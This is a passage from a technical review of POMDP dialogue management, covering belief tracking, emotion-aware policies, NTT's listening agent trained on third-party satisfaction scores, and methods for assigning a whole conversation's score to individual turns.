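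The number of lines grows very fast. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 plans for one turn, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. An exact algorithm can discard the many lines that are never the best at any belief, but it has to solve an optimisation problem for each line to identify them.

Point-based value iteration avoids most of this work by planning for a limited set of beliefs:

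1. Choose a set of beliefs, typically ones that arise in simulated conversations.
2. At each chosen belief, try every action and work out the beliefs that could follow it. For each of these, find the highest line from the previous round.
3. Combine those lines with the immediate reward to get one new line per action, and keep only the line that is highest at the chosen belief.
4. Repeat with the new set of lines until the values settle.

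For the tutor with two turns left, three beliefs are enough:

| Probability that the student feels bad | Best first action | Plan's value if the student feels good | Plan's value if the student feels bad | Value at this belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | encourage | 8.825 | −18.325 | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | check | 2.555 | 5.795 | 4.175 |
| 0.9 | comfort | −15.4 | 13.6 | 10.7 |

In this small case, the three lines give the exact answer at every belief, and the other 24 are unnecessary. In larger problems, the method may miss a plan that is best only at beliefs outside its set. During a conversation, the program updates its belief, finds the highest line at that belief and takes the first action of that line's plan.

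### Making the problem small enough

Williams recalls that early work on toy dialogue systems confirmed the benefits of POMDPs, but that direct application did not scale to larger systems. Young and colleagues estimate that even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion states, and as many actions and observations. A computer cannot list the transition probabilities for a system that large, let alone find the best plan.

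Part of the solution is to divide the state into the user's goal, the user's latest utterance and the history of the conversation. The belief update then uses separate models of recognition errors, what a user with a given goal would say, how goals change, and what the system should remember. Each is much smaller than a single model of everything.

Systems can also avoid distinguishing goals until they need to. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues group states into partitions and keep one probability for each partition. Before a tourist has mentioned food, all the restaurants can share a partition. If the recogniser picks up "Chinese", the partition splits into Chinese restaurants and everything else. The number of partitions can grow exponentially as the conversation continues, so practical systems have to merge the unlikely ones.

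Bayesian Update of Dialogue State (BUDS), a rival design from Cambridge, keeps a separate belief for each item of information, such as the type of food and the part of town. It covers every possible value but omits many connections between items. In the tourist system that Young and colleagues describe, food and area depend only on the type of venue, so the model does not represent a link between, say, Chinese food and the city centre.

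Choosing an action requires further compression. Most systems track the full belief but make decisions in a summary space, which represents the belief with a few features, such as the probability of the most likely goal and whether the user has confirmed it. A typical system has 5 to 25 features. The policy chooses a general action such as "confirm", and a simple rule fills in what to confirm, usually the most likely value. With 5 features and 10 actions, Young and colleagues found that 750 to 1,000 sample points in summary space were enough.

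Designers have to choose these features, and any information they leave out can't influence the decision. They also write rules to exclude silly actions, such as a greeting halfway through a call. These rules speed up learning, but a badly chosen one may exclude the best action.

Gaussian-process methods can work with the full belief and need far fewer training conversations than standard methods. They estimate Q(b, a), the expected return from taking action a at belief b and following the policy afterwards. A kernel function measures how similar two belief-action pairs are, so the system can apply what it learns from one conversation to similar situations. Su's group used Gaussian-process uncertainty estimates to decide when to question a caller. Here, the same kind of estimate lets training concentrate on actions whose value is still unclear. Researchers have used one Gaussian-process algorithm,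 GP-Sarsa, to train a dialogue policy directly with human users.

### Performance when recognition gets worse

The first application of a POMDP to dialogue, according to Bui and colleagues, was a nursing-home robot that Nicholas Roy and colleagues described in 2000. The model had 13 states, 20 actions and 16 observations, with rewards of 100 for a correct action and −100 for a wrong one. It made fewer mistakes than an MDP version, and it changed its policy when recognition got worse.

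A later experiment, which Young and colleagues reproduce in their review, separated the effect of tracking a belief from the effect of learning a policy. It compared three versions of a system that helped simulated tourists find hotels, restaurants and bars. The conventional version used hand-written rules and accepted only the most likely interpretation of what the user said. The other two used BUDS to track a belief, one with a hand-written policy and the other with a policy learned by reinforcement learning. The reward was again 20 points for success, minus one per turn. The experimenters raised the proportion of incorrect concepts reaching the system from 0 to 50 per cent and averaged each result over 5,000 conversations.

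All three versions did about equally well when errors were rare, which makes sense, since a belief adds little when the top guess is nearly always right. As errors increased, both BUDS versions held up better than the conventional one, and the learned policy did better than the hand-written one. However, the users were simulated, and Young and colleagues warn that POMDP training is "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour" in a simulator. A policy can score very well on the simulator that trained it but poorly in field trials.

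A public test in 2010 compared a hand-written system with two POMDP systems, using real callers to the Pittsburgh bus information line. The hand-written system was slightly more likely to succeed when recognition was good, which Young and colleagues attribute to its long refinement. Both POMDP systems were more likely to succeed at high word error rates, despite much shorter development. The systems came from different teams and differed in more than their treatment of uncertainty, so the test is weaker evidence about belief tracking than the simulation, but it shows that the advantage under noise also appeared with real callers.

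### Adding the user's emotion

The hidden state can include how the user feels. Bui and colleagues tested this on a simulated rescue worker who needs a route out of an unsafe tunnel and has to tell the system where he is. The hidden state contains his location, his last action, whether he has stated his location, and whether he is stressed. The system observes what he seems to have said and whether he seems stressed, and each observation is wrong 10 per cent of the time. It can ask for or confirm his location, give a route, or hand over to a human operator. It gains 10 points for the right route and loses 10 for a wrong one, 3 for a handover, and 1 for most other turns.

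In this model, a calm user always answers correctly, while a stressed user sometimes makes mistakes, though fewer on yes-or-no confirmation questions. For instance, if stressed users answer 60 per cent of open questions wrongly, they answer 40 per cent of confirmation questions wrongly. The system can therefore use evidence of stress to judge how far to trust an answer.

The researchers compared the policy that tracked stress with one that ignored it, varying the rate of errors caused by stress from 0 to 0.8. The two earned the same average return when stress caused no errors, and the policy that tracked stress did better at every rate from 0.1 upwards. It also beat three hand-written strategies and a policy that maximized only the next reward. The best hand-written strategy was to ask for the location, confirm it if the user sounded stressed, and otherwise give the route.

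The comparison favours the policy that tracks stress, because its planner used the same model as the simulated user, including exactly how often stress led to errors. In the other policy's model, stress never led to errors. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable model of a real person's stress would be very hard to obtain, and suggest testing with real users.

The reward also does not depend on how the user feels. In these experiments, the system's mistakes did not increase the user's stress, although the model allows for that effect. The system therefore had an incentive to detect stress but not to relieve it. Third-party satisfaction ratings could add an incentive to relieve it.

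With three possible locations, the model has 61 states, 8 actions and 10 observations. The researchers solved it with Perseus, a randomised form of point-based value iteration, using 1,000 sample beliefs and 60 seconds of planning. Perseus could not handle more than 15 locations, or 1,021 states. The same group's restaurant information system would have had more than 600 million states with emotion included and more than 300 million without it. They proposed handling that system with simple rules at the top level and a separate, approximate model for each item of information.

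### Language models and hidden mental states

In 2013, Young and colleagues still thought commercial use of POMDP systems was probably some way off. Language models have since made much of the POMDP framework optional, because they generate a reply from the conversation so far without a list of hidden states or an explicit belief update. Åström's result suggests why this can work. A correct belief summarizes the history, so a model that reads the full history has at least as much information. The model still has to learn what that history implies about the user.

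Recent work on emotional support makes the user's hidden state part of the training environment. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user, MindFlow, that runs on a large language model. MindFlow stores how positive or negative the user feels, how agitated they are, and a short written account of how they see the problem and plan to deal with it. After every reply, it updates this state, uses it to write the user's next message, and calculates a reward from the change in state.

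The structure matches a POMDP, with the user's mental state as the hidden state, the user's messages as observations and the system's replies as actions. The language model being trained receives only the messages, and nothing computes a probability distribution over mental states. The reward comes from the simulator's record of the mental state, which a system talking to a real person wouldn't have.

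MindFlow also uses the hidden state to set how much advice and comfort each count. Its premise is that people are most open to advice when moderately agitated and need comfort when very upset. Each simulated user has a curve that turns agitation, on a scale from 0 to 1, into a weight for advice, and comfort gets the remaining weight. For a user whose curve is 16x²(1 − x)², advice has a weight of 1 at an agitation of 0.5, 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.13 at 0.9.

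To score a reply, the training method, NeMo, resets the simulator to the user's mental state when they received it, continues the conversation for a few turns, and measures the change in the user's emotional state and understanding of the problem. If both improve or both get worse, NeMo combines the changes using the weights from the curve. If one improves while the other gets worse, it weights them equally. Bo and colleagues intend this to stop a gain in one from offsetting a loss in the other, but equal weights only limit the offset. An emotional gain of 6 and a cognitive loss of 2 still produce a reward of 2.

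The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and tested it on 100 simulated users. The score averages emotional improvement and cognitive progress:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training | 58.91 |
| RLVER, the best earlier method, with a reward based on emotion | 66.88 |
| NeMo after its initial imitation stage | 73.48 |
| NeMo with weights from the curve in every case | 72.80 |
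| NeMo with equal weights in every case | 74.51 |
| Full NeMo | 79.09 |

The imitation stage accounts for 14.57 of the 20.18 points gained. In that stage, a larger model was given the simulated user's hidden needs and rewrote the replies, and the small model learned to imitate the rewrites that met those needs. Knowledge of the hidden state therefore helped mainly by producing better examples. Using the curve's weights in every case scored slightly lower than imitation alone, so the weights seem to help only when combined with the exception for conflicting changes. The differences between the middle versions are small enough that some may be noise.

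On simulated users with different agitation curves, NeMo's lead over RLVER shrank from 12.21 points to 3.50, so part of its advantage depends on the users it trained on. Qwen3.5-Plus, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 80.73 on the original test users without NeMo's training. Four human annotators compared complete conversations and preferred NeMo to RLVER on most of the qualities they judged. This is some evidence from outside the simulator, though only from third-party raters.

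These experiments compare ways of training a language model, but every version works from the messages alone, so they don't test whether an explicit belief about the user's state would improve its replies. The older systems suggest where one might help. The tutor's belief included a numerical measure of uncertainty, which the program used to calculate when checking was worth a turn. A designer could also inspect that number and correct the assumptions behind it.

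## A listening agent trained on one outsider's scores

To build NTT's listening agent, Meguro and colleagues fitted a statistical model that turned the outsider's scores for whole chats into rewards for individual dialogue acts. They then used these rewards to train a POMDP to choose acts. They tested the policy on simulated chats that other outsiders judged, and later with people who thought they were chatting with a machine.

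The agent chose only dialogue-act labels, so in both tests people had to turn the labels into sentences. How they did this affected the scores.

### How people listen

Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues began by studying human listeners. For *Analyzing the Characteristics of Listening-oriented Dialogue for Building Listening Agents*, they asked 16 people in their twenties to chat by text for half an hour at a time. The participants first chatted casually, then half became listeners and half speakers. The speakers reported feeling more listened to in the later chats and were no less satisfied. The speakers' own reports are some evidence that this style of listening works for the person talking, but the casual chats always came first, so people may just have warmed up.

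Questions made up 25.8 per cent of the listeners' dialogue acts, compared with 4.1 per cent when the same people chatted casually. Their self-disclosure fell from 66.6 per cent in casual chats to 44.5 per cent when listening. These figures probably overstate the rise in questions, because the people who later became speakers happened to ask most of the questions in the casual chats. Questions made up 21.3 per cent of those people's acts, and the average for both sides was about 13 per cent.

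The researchers wrote dialogue rules based on this analysis and tested them in a Wizard of Oz experiment. *Evaluation of listening-oriented dialogue control rules based on the analysis of HMMs* (Meguro, Minami and colleagues, 2011) reports that users were as satisfied with the rules as with human listeners. Hand-written rules would therefore be a strong baseline for a learned policy.

### The recorded chats

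For the training data, ten listeners and 37 speakers chatted online over 15 days. All were native speakers of Japanese aged 20 to 60. For each chat, the speaker chose a listener and one of 20 topics, such as pets, money or health. The chats lasted about ten minutes each. The researchers told the listeners to make it easy for speakers to say what they wanted.

The 1,260 chats contain 67,801 labelled dialogue acts, or about 54 per chat. Meguro and colleagues gave every act in a chat the rater's score for that chat. For the first version of the agent, they used only the 250 chats about food, the most popular topic, to see whether the method worked on a small set.

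### Fitting a model to the chats

A dynamic Bayesian network is a probability model of a process that unfolds in steps. It specifies which variables directly affect which others, both within a step and from one step to the next, and has a table of probabilities for each dependence. The listening agent's network has five variables:

| Symbol | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| o | the speaker's dialogue act | 33 |
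| a | the listener's dialogue act | 33 |
| s_o | the hidden state of the dialogue | 16 |
| s_a | the act that a human listener would use next | 33 |
| d | the rater's score | 7 |

The researchers added "skip" to the original 32 acts, making 33. The model requires speaker and listener to alternate, with one act each, but people often type several sentences at once. If a listener sympathises and then asks a question, the data contain a skip by the speaker between the two acts.

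No annotator labelled the dialogue state, s_o, and its 16 values have no names. Fitting only selects values that help to explain the acts and the scores, though one value might cover the opening of a chat and another the middle of a story. In the network, the next dialogue state depends on the current one and on what the listener does. The dialogue state also affects what the speaker is likely to say.

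Expectation maximisation (EM) can estimate the probability tables even though the states are hidden:

1. Start with a guess for every table.
2. Use the current tables to calculate how probable each hidden state is at each point in the recorded chats.
3. Re-estimate the tables by counting, with each point counting towards a state in proportion to that state's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tables settle.

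Suppose the recordings contained only three questions by listeners, in chats that the rater scored 6, 5 and 2. Step 2 gives one particular state a probability of 0.9 at the first question, 0.5 at the second and 0.1 at the third. The expected score for asking a question in that state is then

(0.9 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 5.4

The third chat scored badly, but it barely affects the result because the dialogue was probably in a different state when the listener asked that question.

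EM can produce different tables from different starting guesses, so in their study of human listeners, the researchers fitted 100 simpler models for each number of states from 1 to 10 and chose among the thousand using a criterion that penalises extra states. Meguro and colleagues later suspected that the agent's 16 states were too few when it produced some odd sequences.

In *POMDP dialogue control using action durations*, Minami, Meguro and colleagues (2011) describe how to turn the fitted network into a POMDP. The probabilities for states and observations carry over almost unchanged. The expected score becomes a reward, and the policy now chooses the listener's act. Point-based value iteration then finds the policy.

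### The two rewards

The satisfaction reward is the rater's expected score:

r₁(s_o, a) = Σ d × Pr(d | s_o, a)

The sum runs over the scores from 1 to 7, so if a state and act lead to a 4 half the time and a 6 half the time, their reward is 5.

The 2010 paper defines this probability inconsistently. Its description of the network gives Pr(d | s_o), which depends only on the dialogue state, but its reward formula also conditions on the action. If the probability depends only on the state, a greeting and a question in the same state earn the same satisfaction reward, and the scores can influence the agent only through the states that each act leads to. If it also depends on the action, the two acts can earn different rewards immediately. The researchers probably built the second version, since their later papers describe r₁ as a function of both state and action, and they assume that greetings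 have their own satisfaction reward when explaining how the agent stopped greeting people.

The smoothness reward, r₂, encourages the agent to do what human listeners usually do. It is 10 when the agent's act matches s_a and 0 otherwise. The agent cannot observe s_a, but its belief about s_a is a forecast of a human listener's next act, based on everything said so far. If the forecast gives a greeting a probability of 0.5, the average smoothness reward for greeting is 10 × 0.5 = 5. An act's average immediate reward is therefore its expected score plus ten times its predicted probability.

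Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Act | Expected score | Predicted probability | Smoothness reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Question | 6.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 10.1 |

The question has the highest total, although a greeting is more likely in human chats. If the rater had given every chat 4.5, the question's total would drop to 8.5, below the greeting's. A greeting could then score highest again on the next turn, because the act that most often follows a greeting in the recordings is another greeting. The curry chat, for instance, opens with three in a row: "Good evening", an announcement of the topic, and "Nice to meet you, too". People move on after a few greetings, but a policy that always picks the most likely act may repeat them indefinitely.

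The weight of 10 means that one point on the rater's scale counts as much as ten percentage points of predicted probability. In the example, the question scores higher at any weight below 16, and the greeting at any weight above it. The designers had to choose the weight themselves because the rater never judged how much satisfaction a natural flow is worth.

Because the policy also counts future rewards, the agent may sometimes choose an act with a lower immediate total.

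### The simulation test

Meguro and colleagues compared six sources of dialogue-act sequences. The first two were POMDPs, one with both rewards and one with only the smoothness reward. They obtained the second by giving every chat the same score. The third was a hidden Markov model, which has hidden states but no rewards, and it always chose the listener's most likely act. The fourth used a set of rules in which the speaker and listener exchanged greetings, the listener asked a question, the speaker made a matching disclosure, and the listener responded with sympathy or self-disclosure. The last two were random labels and sequences from the recorded human chats.

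A string of labels is hard to judge, so 16 people wrote chats to fit the sequences. Each writer received two everyday situations that matched their own life, such as eating grilled salmon at home with the family at six on a weekday, and wrote one chat per source for each situation. This kept the subject matter similar across the six sources. They wrote 192 chats in total, 32 for each source.

Three new judges read the chats, imagined themselves as the speaker, and rated from 1 to 7 whether they would have felt listened to. The training rater had answered the same question.

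The table below adds two other measurements. Perplexity is roughly the number of acts that remain plausible at each step given the previous two. The correlations compare how often each act occurs in a system's output and in human chats. They come from *POMDPを用いた聞き役対話システムの対話制御* (Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues, 2011), a Japanese account of the same test.

| Source of the sequence | Judges' average score | Perplexity | Correlation with human chats |
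|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 6.07 | 1.7 | 0.61 |
| Recorded human chats | 5.22 | 27.4 | – |
| POMDP with both rewards | 3.76 | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| Random | 2.67 | 72.8 | 0.04 |
| Hidden Markov model | 1.17 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| POMDP with smoothness only | 1.16 | 2.5 | 0.36 |

All the differences in score are statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Both did worse than random labels. They scored close to the minimum because they kept repeating the same acts, and in particular never stopped greeting.

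The POMDP with both rewards greeted the speaker several times and then moved on to questions and self-disclosure. The researchers explain that greetings occur in every chat, good or bad, so their expected score is close to the average. Other acts and states have higher expected scores, so the agent moves on. It still produced some unnatural sequences. In one chat, the speaker says it is normal to eat with your family at home, and the listener replies, "Thanks", then asks about brothers and sisters. The Japanese account attributes such sequences to giving every act the score of its whole chat.

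The gap between 3.76 and 1.16 shows that adding the scores helped, but not that the agent learned what makes people feel heard. If the researchers had shuffled the scores among the chats before training, greetings would still have had an average expected score, and some other acts would have scored above average by luck. That might have been enough to break the greeting loop. The experiment did not include a POMDP trained on shuffled scores, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the rater's judgement and how much from any variation in the rewards.

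The judges' scores partly measure how easily the writers could turn a sequence of labels into a coherent chat, so the human sequences' lower score does not mean that the rules listen better than people. The original chats made sense because of their content, but the writers had only the labels and had to invent new content. Meguro and colleagues note that this was harder for the human sequences because they were less regular, and that the rules' sequences were easy to write for.

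The rules had another advantage because they generated both sides of the conversation, including a speaker who answered each question with a matching self-disclosure. The POMDP's speaker came from probabilities in its fitted model and could be much less cooperative. Some of the gap between 6.07 and 3.76 may therefore come from differences between the simulated speakers, and a real system would not control its speaker.

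The two systems that repeated themselves scored badly, and Meguro's group concludes from the perplexities that chat needs some randomness. Repetition seems a better explanation for the low scores than a lack of randomness, because the rule-based system has the lowest perplexity of all and the highest score. The group set that system aside because it was predictable by design, but its score still shows that a predictable conversation can satisfy the judges if it keeps moving.

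### When one act takes over

Later simulations showed that the satisfaction reward can cause repetition too. Minami and colleagues used a version of the agent that predicted each act from the two before it, again trained on the 250 food chats. They varied the weight on smoothness and simulated 1,000 conversations of 50 turns. They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if a system always produces the same act and rises as it spreads its choices more evenly. They estimated satisfaction from the average score that each pair of speaker's act and listener's reply received in the recordings.

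| Weight on smoothness | Entropy | Estimated satisfaction | Entropy with a limit on repetition | Estimated satisfaction with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.41 | 3.68 | 1.56 | 3.73 |
| 15 | 1.63 | 3.74 | 1.71 | 3.76 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 5.91 | 1.49 | 4.60 |
| Recorded chats | 2.63 | 3.70 | – | – |

At a weight of 10, estimated satisfaction was far higher than in the human chats, but the system produced almost nothing except one act. That act must have been rare among human listeners, because the squared differences between the simulated and recorded frequencies add up to 1.04, which is too large for the repetition of a common act. The expected score for a rare act is based on very few chats, so it can be very high by luck. The policy probably repeated an act whose score was high for this reason.

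Minami's group did not present the estimate of 5.91 as a success. They point out that it is close to the quantity the policy was trained to maximise, so it can't serve as an independent test of the system.

A second study, *POMDP Dialogue Control using Action Duration* (Minami, Meguro and colleagues, 2011), used 1,259 chats scored from 0 to 6 by two outsiders and assumed that the system misrecognised 40 per cent of the speaker's acts. With weights of 5, 10 and 15, the system mostly chose to skip, or say nothing. With a weight of 0, so that only satisfaction counted, it produced too many fillers and expressions of admiration, such as "Uh" and "Ha-ha". Estimated satisfaction was 3.81 at a weight of 0 and 2.84 at a weight of 10.

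The same weight led to a highly rated rare act in one study and to silence in the other. The studies differed in their data, raters and recognition errors, so it is unclear which of these caused the different results. A designer who changes any of them would have to recheck the weight.

To address this, the researchers limited repetition directly. They counted how long human listeners kept using the same act, and in the simulation they made the system more likely to switch to its second choice the longer it repeated an act. This increased variety at every weight in both studies. But it did not change the rewards, so the policy's first choice could still be to repeat an act, with a separate rule to prevent it.

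### The test with real users

*Wizard of Oz evaluation of listening-oriented dialogue control using POMDP* (2011) acknowledges that the simulation could not show whether the method would work in real conversations, so the group ran a Wizard of Oz experiment. Meguro, Minami and colleagues (2012) describe the procedure most fully in *Wizard of Oz experiment of listening-oriented dialogue control using POMDPs*.

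Fourteen users each had 14 text chats about food, one for each pairing of seven systems and two wizards, for a total of 196 chats. Each chat lasted 15 minutes. The wizard read the user's message and labelled its dialogue acts, and the system chose the acts for the reply. The wizard then turned these into sentences using prepared templates, filling any blanks with a suitable word from a given category. *Learning to control listening-oriented dialogue using partially observable markov decision processes* (2013), the group's journal article, calls this arrangement a hybrid dialogue controller.

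After each chat, the user rated from 1 to 7 how good a listener the system had been. These ratings measure how well the policy satisfied the people it was meant to satisfy.

The researchers trained the new version on 1,259 chats about all topics and made two changes. The first let the agent use several acts in one reply. After choosing an act, it predicted whether the user would skip. If so, it added another act, and otherwise it sent the reply. If its first choice for the start of a reply was a skip, it took its second choice, because starting with a skip would mean ignoring the user. The second change made the agent update its belief about its own behaviour, s_a, to reflect the act it had just chosen. The 2010 version had remained uncertain about s_a even after choosing an act.

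The seven systems were the POMDP with both rewards, a POMDP with only the satisfaction reward, one with only the smoothness reward, the hand-written rules, a hidden Markov model, random choice, and a version in which the wizard chose the acts freely.

The POMDP did worse with either reward alone than with both. With both, users rated it about as highly as the rules and significantly higher than the other systems. Taken literally, this means it also beat the wizard's free choices, which would be surprising, but the 2012 paper does not comment on it. The group's English abstracts claim only that it beat the other statistical models, which is the safer conclusion.

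In one sample chat, at least, the agent avoided the greeting loop. The chat includes the values that the agent gave to its best options. At the start, it valued a greeting at 26.0 and a question about what the user would like at 24.9, so it greeted the user. (The two rewards can add up to at most 17 in one turn, so these values evidently include future rewards.) After the user returned the greeting, the agent valued another greeting at only 21.1 and the question at 24.0, and the wizard typed a question about whether the user would like to try sea grapes, an edible seaweed.

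For each of the next two replies, however, the agent's first choice was to skip. It valued skipping at 25.6 and then 24.1, several points above any other action. A hand-written rule against starting with a skip made it use its second choice, so it first said it liked eating sea grapes in Okinawa and then asked, "Is that so?" The conversation was reasonable partly because this rule overrode the learned policy. The same tendency towards silence had appeared in Minami's simulations.

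### Why random choice did well

Users preferred random choice to the hidden Markov model and to either reward alone. Meguro and colleagues suggest two reasons, the first of which is reply length. Listeners in the training data averaged 1.6 acts per turn, so the trained systems usually produced one or two. The chat program in the new experiment encouraged longer messages, and users averaged 2.4 acts per turn. The random system used between one and four, or 2.5 on average if each number was equally likely. Its replies were about as long as the users' messages, which may have made it seem more human.

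The second reason is that the wizard could make an arbitrary question fit the conversation by filling in a blank with something relevant. About half the dialogue acts, the questions and self-disclosures, had templates with blanks. The researchers say that a random reply almost always contained at least one of these acts, though a rough calculation based on one to four acts per reply gives about 77 per cent.

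The wizards' ratings suggest that this second reason is incomplete. After each chat, the wizard scored how suitable the system's dialogue acts had been for a listener. The wizards saw the act labels directly, so the wording of the templates should not have affected their scores. They still ranked the systems in the same order as the users did, except that the POMDP and the rules swapped places. They too rated random choice above the hidden Markov model and the single-reward POMDPs. The length of the replies or repetition by the other systems could explain this.

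Meguro's group also take the wizards' ranking as evidence that the POMDP controls the dialogue better than the rules. This evidence is weak because there were only two wizards and the difference between the POMDP and the rules does not appear to be statistically significant.

The POMDP's own score also reflects the wizard's help, since users were rating the policy together with a person who understood every message and chose many of the words. All the systems had this help, which makes comparisons between them fairer, but systems that asked more questions gave the wizard more material to use. An automatic version would have to cope with mislabelled messages and fill in the blanks itself.

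### From the rater's scores to the users'

The comparison between the POMDP with both rewards and the one with smoothness alone is the most useful for judging third-party ratings, because the two differ in whether they used the satisfaction scores. Real users preferred the one that did. In the simulation, outsiders judged a policy trained on an outsider's scores, so a shared misunderstanding of what speakers want could have gone unnoticed. In the Wizard of Oz test, people who had taken part in the conversation also rated the policy that used the scores higher.

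The missing test with shuffled scores matters here too, because variation in the rewards alone might explain the users' preference. The satisfaction reward did poorly without the smoothness reward, but a policy trained on the smoothness reward and shuffled scores could still have done as well as the combined policy.

It is also unclear whether the second test evaluated a policy trained on one person's scores. The 2010 paper describes a single rater. By the time of Minami's second study, two outsiders had scored the collection, and the 2012 paper does not specify whose scores it used. If it used both raters' scores, the result is better evidence for third-party ratings in general than for relying on one rater.

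Neither test compared training on an outsider's scores with training on users' scores, so the argument for using an outsider because of their consistency remains untested. To test it, the researchers would have had to train a second policy on the original speakers' ratings and have new users compare the two policies. They could also have asked an outsider to score the 196 Wizard of Oz chats, which the users had already rated, to measure how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

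The rule-based system used no satisfaction scores, yet users rated it about as highly as the POMDP, which makes it harder to argue that those scores were necessary. Meguro and colleagues reply that an expert spent several months analysing conversations to write the rules, whereas the POMDP learned from data. But to produce that data, people had to hold more than 1,200 chats, label tens of thousands of dialogue acts and score every conversation. The researchers called the collection very costly and suggested using Twitter conversations in future. The learned policy may be easier to extend to new situations, which was the original argument against rules, but the experiment didn't test this because both systems were used in the same kind of 15-minute chats about food.

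Average ratings can also hide differences between users. In the group's study of human listeners, a model distinguished chats with the more playful speakers from chats with the less playful ones 94 per cent of the time. The more playful speakers talked about themselves more and took longer turns. There were only eight speakers, and the same method did much worse with the other personality traits, so this could be a chance result. If it is real, a policy that makes one user feel heard could make another feel interrupted.

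## Dividing one score among many turns

The rater for the listening agent gave each chat one score, but the policy needed a reward for every dialogue act. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each turn contributed to a score for the whole conversation. Meguro and colleagues chose the simplest solution and gave every act the score of its chat.

### Giving every turn the whole score

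Suppose two chats have scores of 2 and 6. Both open with a greeting, but only the second contains an idle remark about the weather. If we give each act the score of its chat, the greeting averages 4 and the remark gets 6. The remark scores higher only because it occurred in the better chat.

More data solves part of this problem. If people mention the weather equally often in good and bad chats, the remark's average score moves towards the average for all chats. But if they mention it mostly when a chat is already going well, its score stays high however many chats the researchers collect.

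Whole-conversation scores cause less bias when the system chooses some of its acts at random during training. Over enough conversations, a helpful act will lead to higher scores than its alternatives. But this takes many conversations, because every other turn also affects the score. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to speed this up in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*. They trained neural networks on simulated dialogues to spread the overall evaluation back over the turns. Policies learned faster with these extra rewards, both in simulation and with real users.

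### Matching acts to scores

Higashinaka and colleagues tried to use only overall scores to infer how satisfaction changes during a chat. They sorted the chats into seven groups by score and fitted a separate hidden Markov model to each group. Each model had one state for the speaker's acts and one for the listener's. They then linked the seven models into one. For a new chat, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path through the states, and each act gets the score of the group that its state came from.

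Greetings are a problem for this method because they occur in every group. The researchers therefore added common states, trained on all the chats. These states have no score, so an act assigned to one takes the score of the act before it. For example, the path 1, 2, common, common, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 2, 1.

At first, adding these states made no difference, because the most probable path never went through them. The solution was to pair each group's model with a copy of the common states, retrain each pair on that group's chats, average the copies, and repeat until the models converged. This moved greetings and other shared acts into the common states and left each group's model with the acts more typical of its score.

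The test used 100 listening chats in which the rater had also scored each of the listener's utterances. These are the results for how good a listener the person was:

| Model | Exact matches | Mean error | Exact matches, with all seven scores weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.143 | 1.890 | 0.143 |
| No common states | 0.075 | 2.237 | 0.121 |
| Common states, retrained in pairs | 0.199 | 1.634 | 0.224 |
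| The same, with twice as many common states | 0.206 | 1.634 | 0.200 |
| Trained on turn-level scores | 0.422 | 0.852 | 0.227 |

The last model follows *Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models* (Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues, 2009), which treats the user's opinion as a process that evolves during the conversation. The model was right about twice as often as the best model trained on overall scores, and its mean error was about half as large.

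The lead is smaller in the right-hand column, which counts rare scores as heavily as common ones. A model that always guessed the same score would get 0.143 there, while training on turn-level scores gives 0.227 and training on overall scores gives up to 0.224. Most of the advantage in the other columns therefore seems to come from learning which scores are common. Neither kind of training produced a model that was good at predicting a turn's score from dialogue-act labels.

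How satisfied someone is after a turn is also different from how much that turn contributed. An "Uh-huh" in the middle of a delightful chat may deserve a 6 for how the chat is going, but it may have added nothing. A system trained with these predictions as rewards would be rewarded for being in a good conversation, even if its latest reply made it slightly worse.

### Solving for the reward of each turn

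El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the overall score as a sum of unknown turn rewards and solve for them. A list of features φ(s) describes each state, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(s). The score v of conversation i is then

vᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ) + noise = θ·μᵢ + noise

where μᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) is a discounted count of how often each feature occurred. The method chooses the weights θ that minimise Σᵢ (vᵢ − θ·μᵢ)², which is ordinary linear regression and has an exact solution:

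θ = (Σᵢ μᵢμᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ μᵢvᵢ

Here is a small example without discounting, in which each kind of act is a feature:

| Chat | Acts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | greeting, nosy question | 2 |
| B | greeting, sympathy, weather remark | 6 |
| C | greeting, sympathy | 6 |
| D | greeting, weather remark | 3 |

Simple averaging gives the weather remark 4.5 and the greeting 4.25. Regression gives the remark 0, because B and C differ only in the remark and have the same score. It then gets 3 for the greeting from chat D, 3 for sympathy from C, and −1 for the nosy question from A.

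The greeting gets 3 because it occurs in every chat and nothing else in the model can account for the baseline. A policy trained on these rewards could learn to keep greeting people, since every greeting adds 3 points. The designer could prevent this with a feature that records whether a greeting has already occurred. Regression also cannot separate acts that always occur together. If every sympathetic reply came with a weather remark, and vice versa, any division of the credit between them would fit equally well.

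The main assumption is that some set of weights reproduces the scores, apart from errors that average to zero. This is a strong assumption about conversation, since one insult can ruin a chat that would otherwise have scored 7 but lowers the score less in a chat that was already heading for a 2. Discounting is also a problem because, at γ = 0.9, the twentieth turn counts for only 13.5 per cent as much as the first, while a rater who has just finished reading may remember the ending best.

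If the assumption holds, the expected squared error in the reward is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of scored conversations. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many conversations for the same error.

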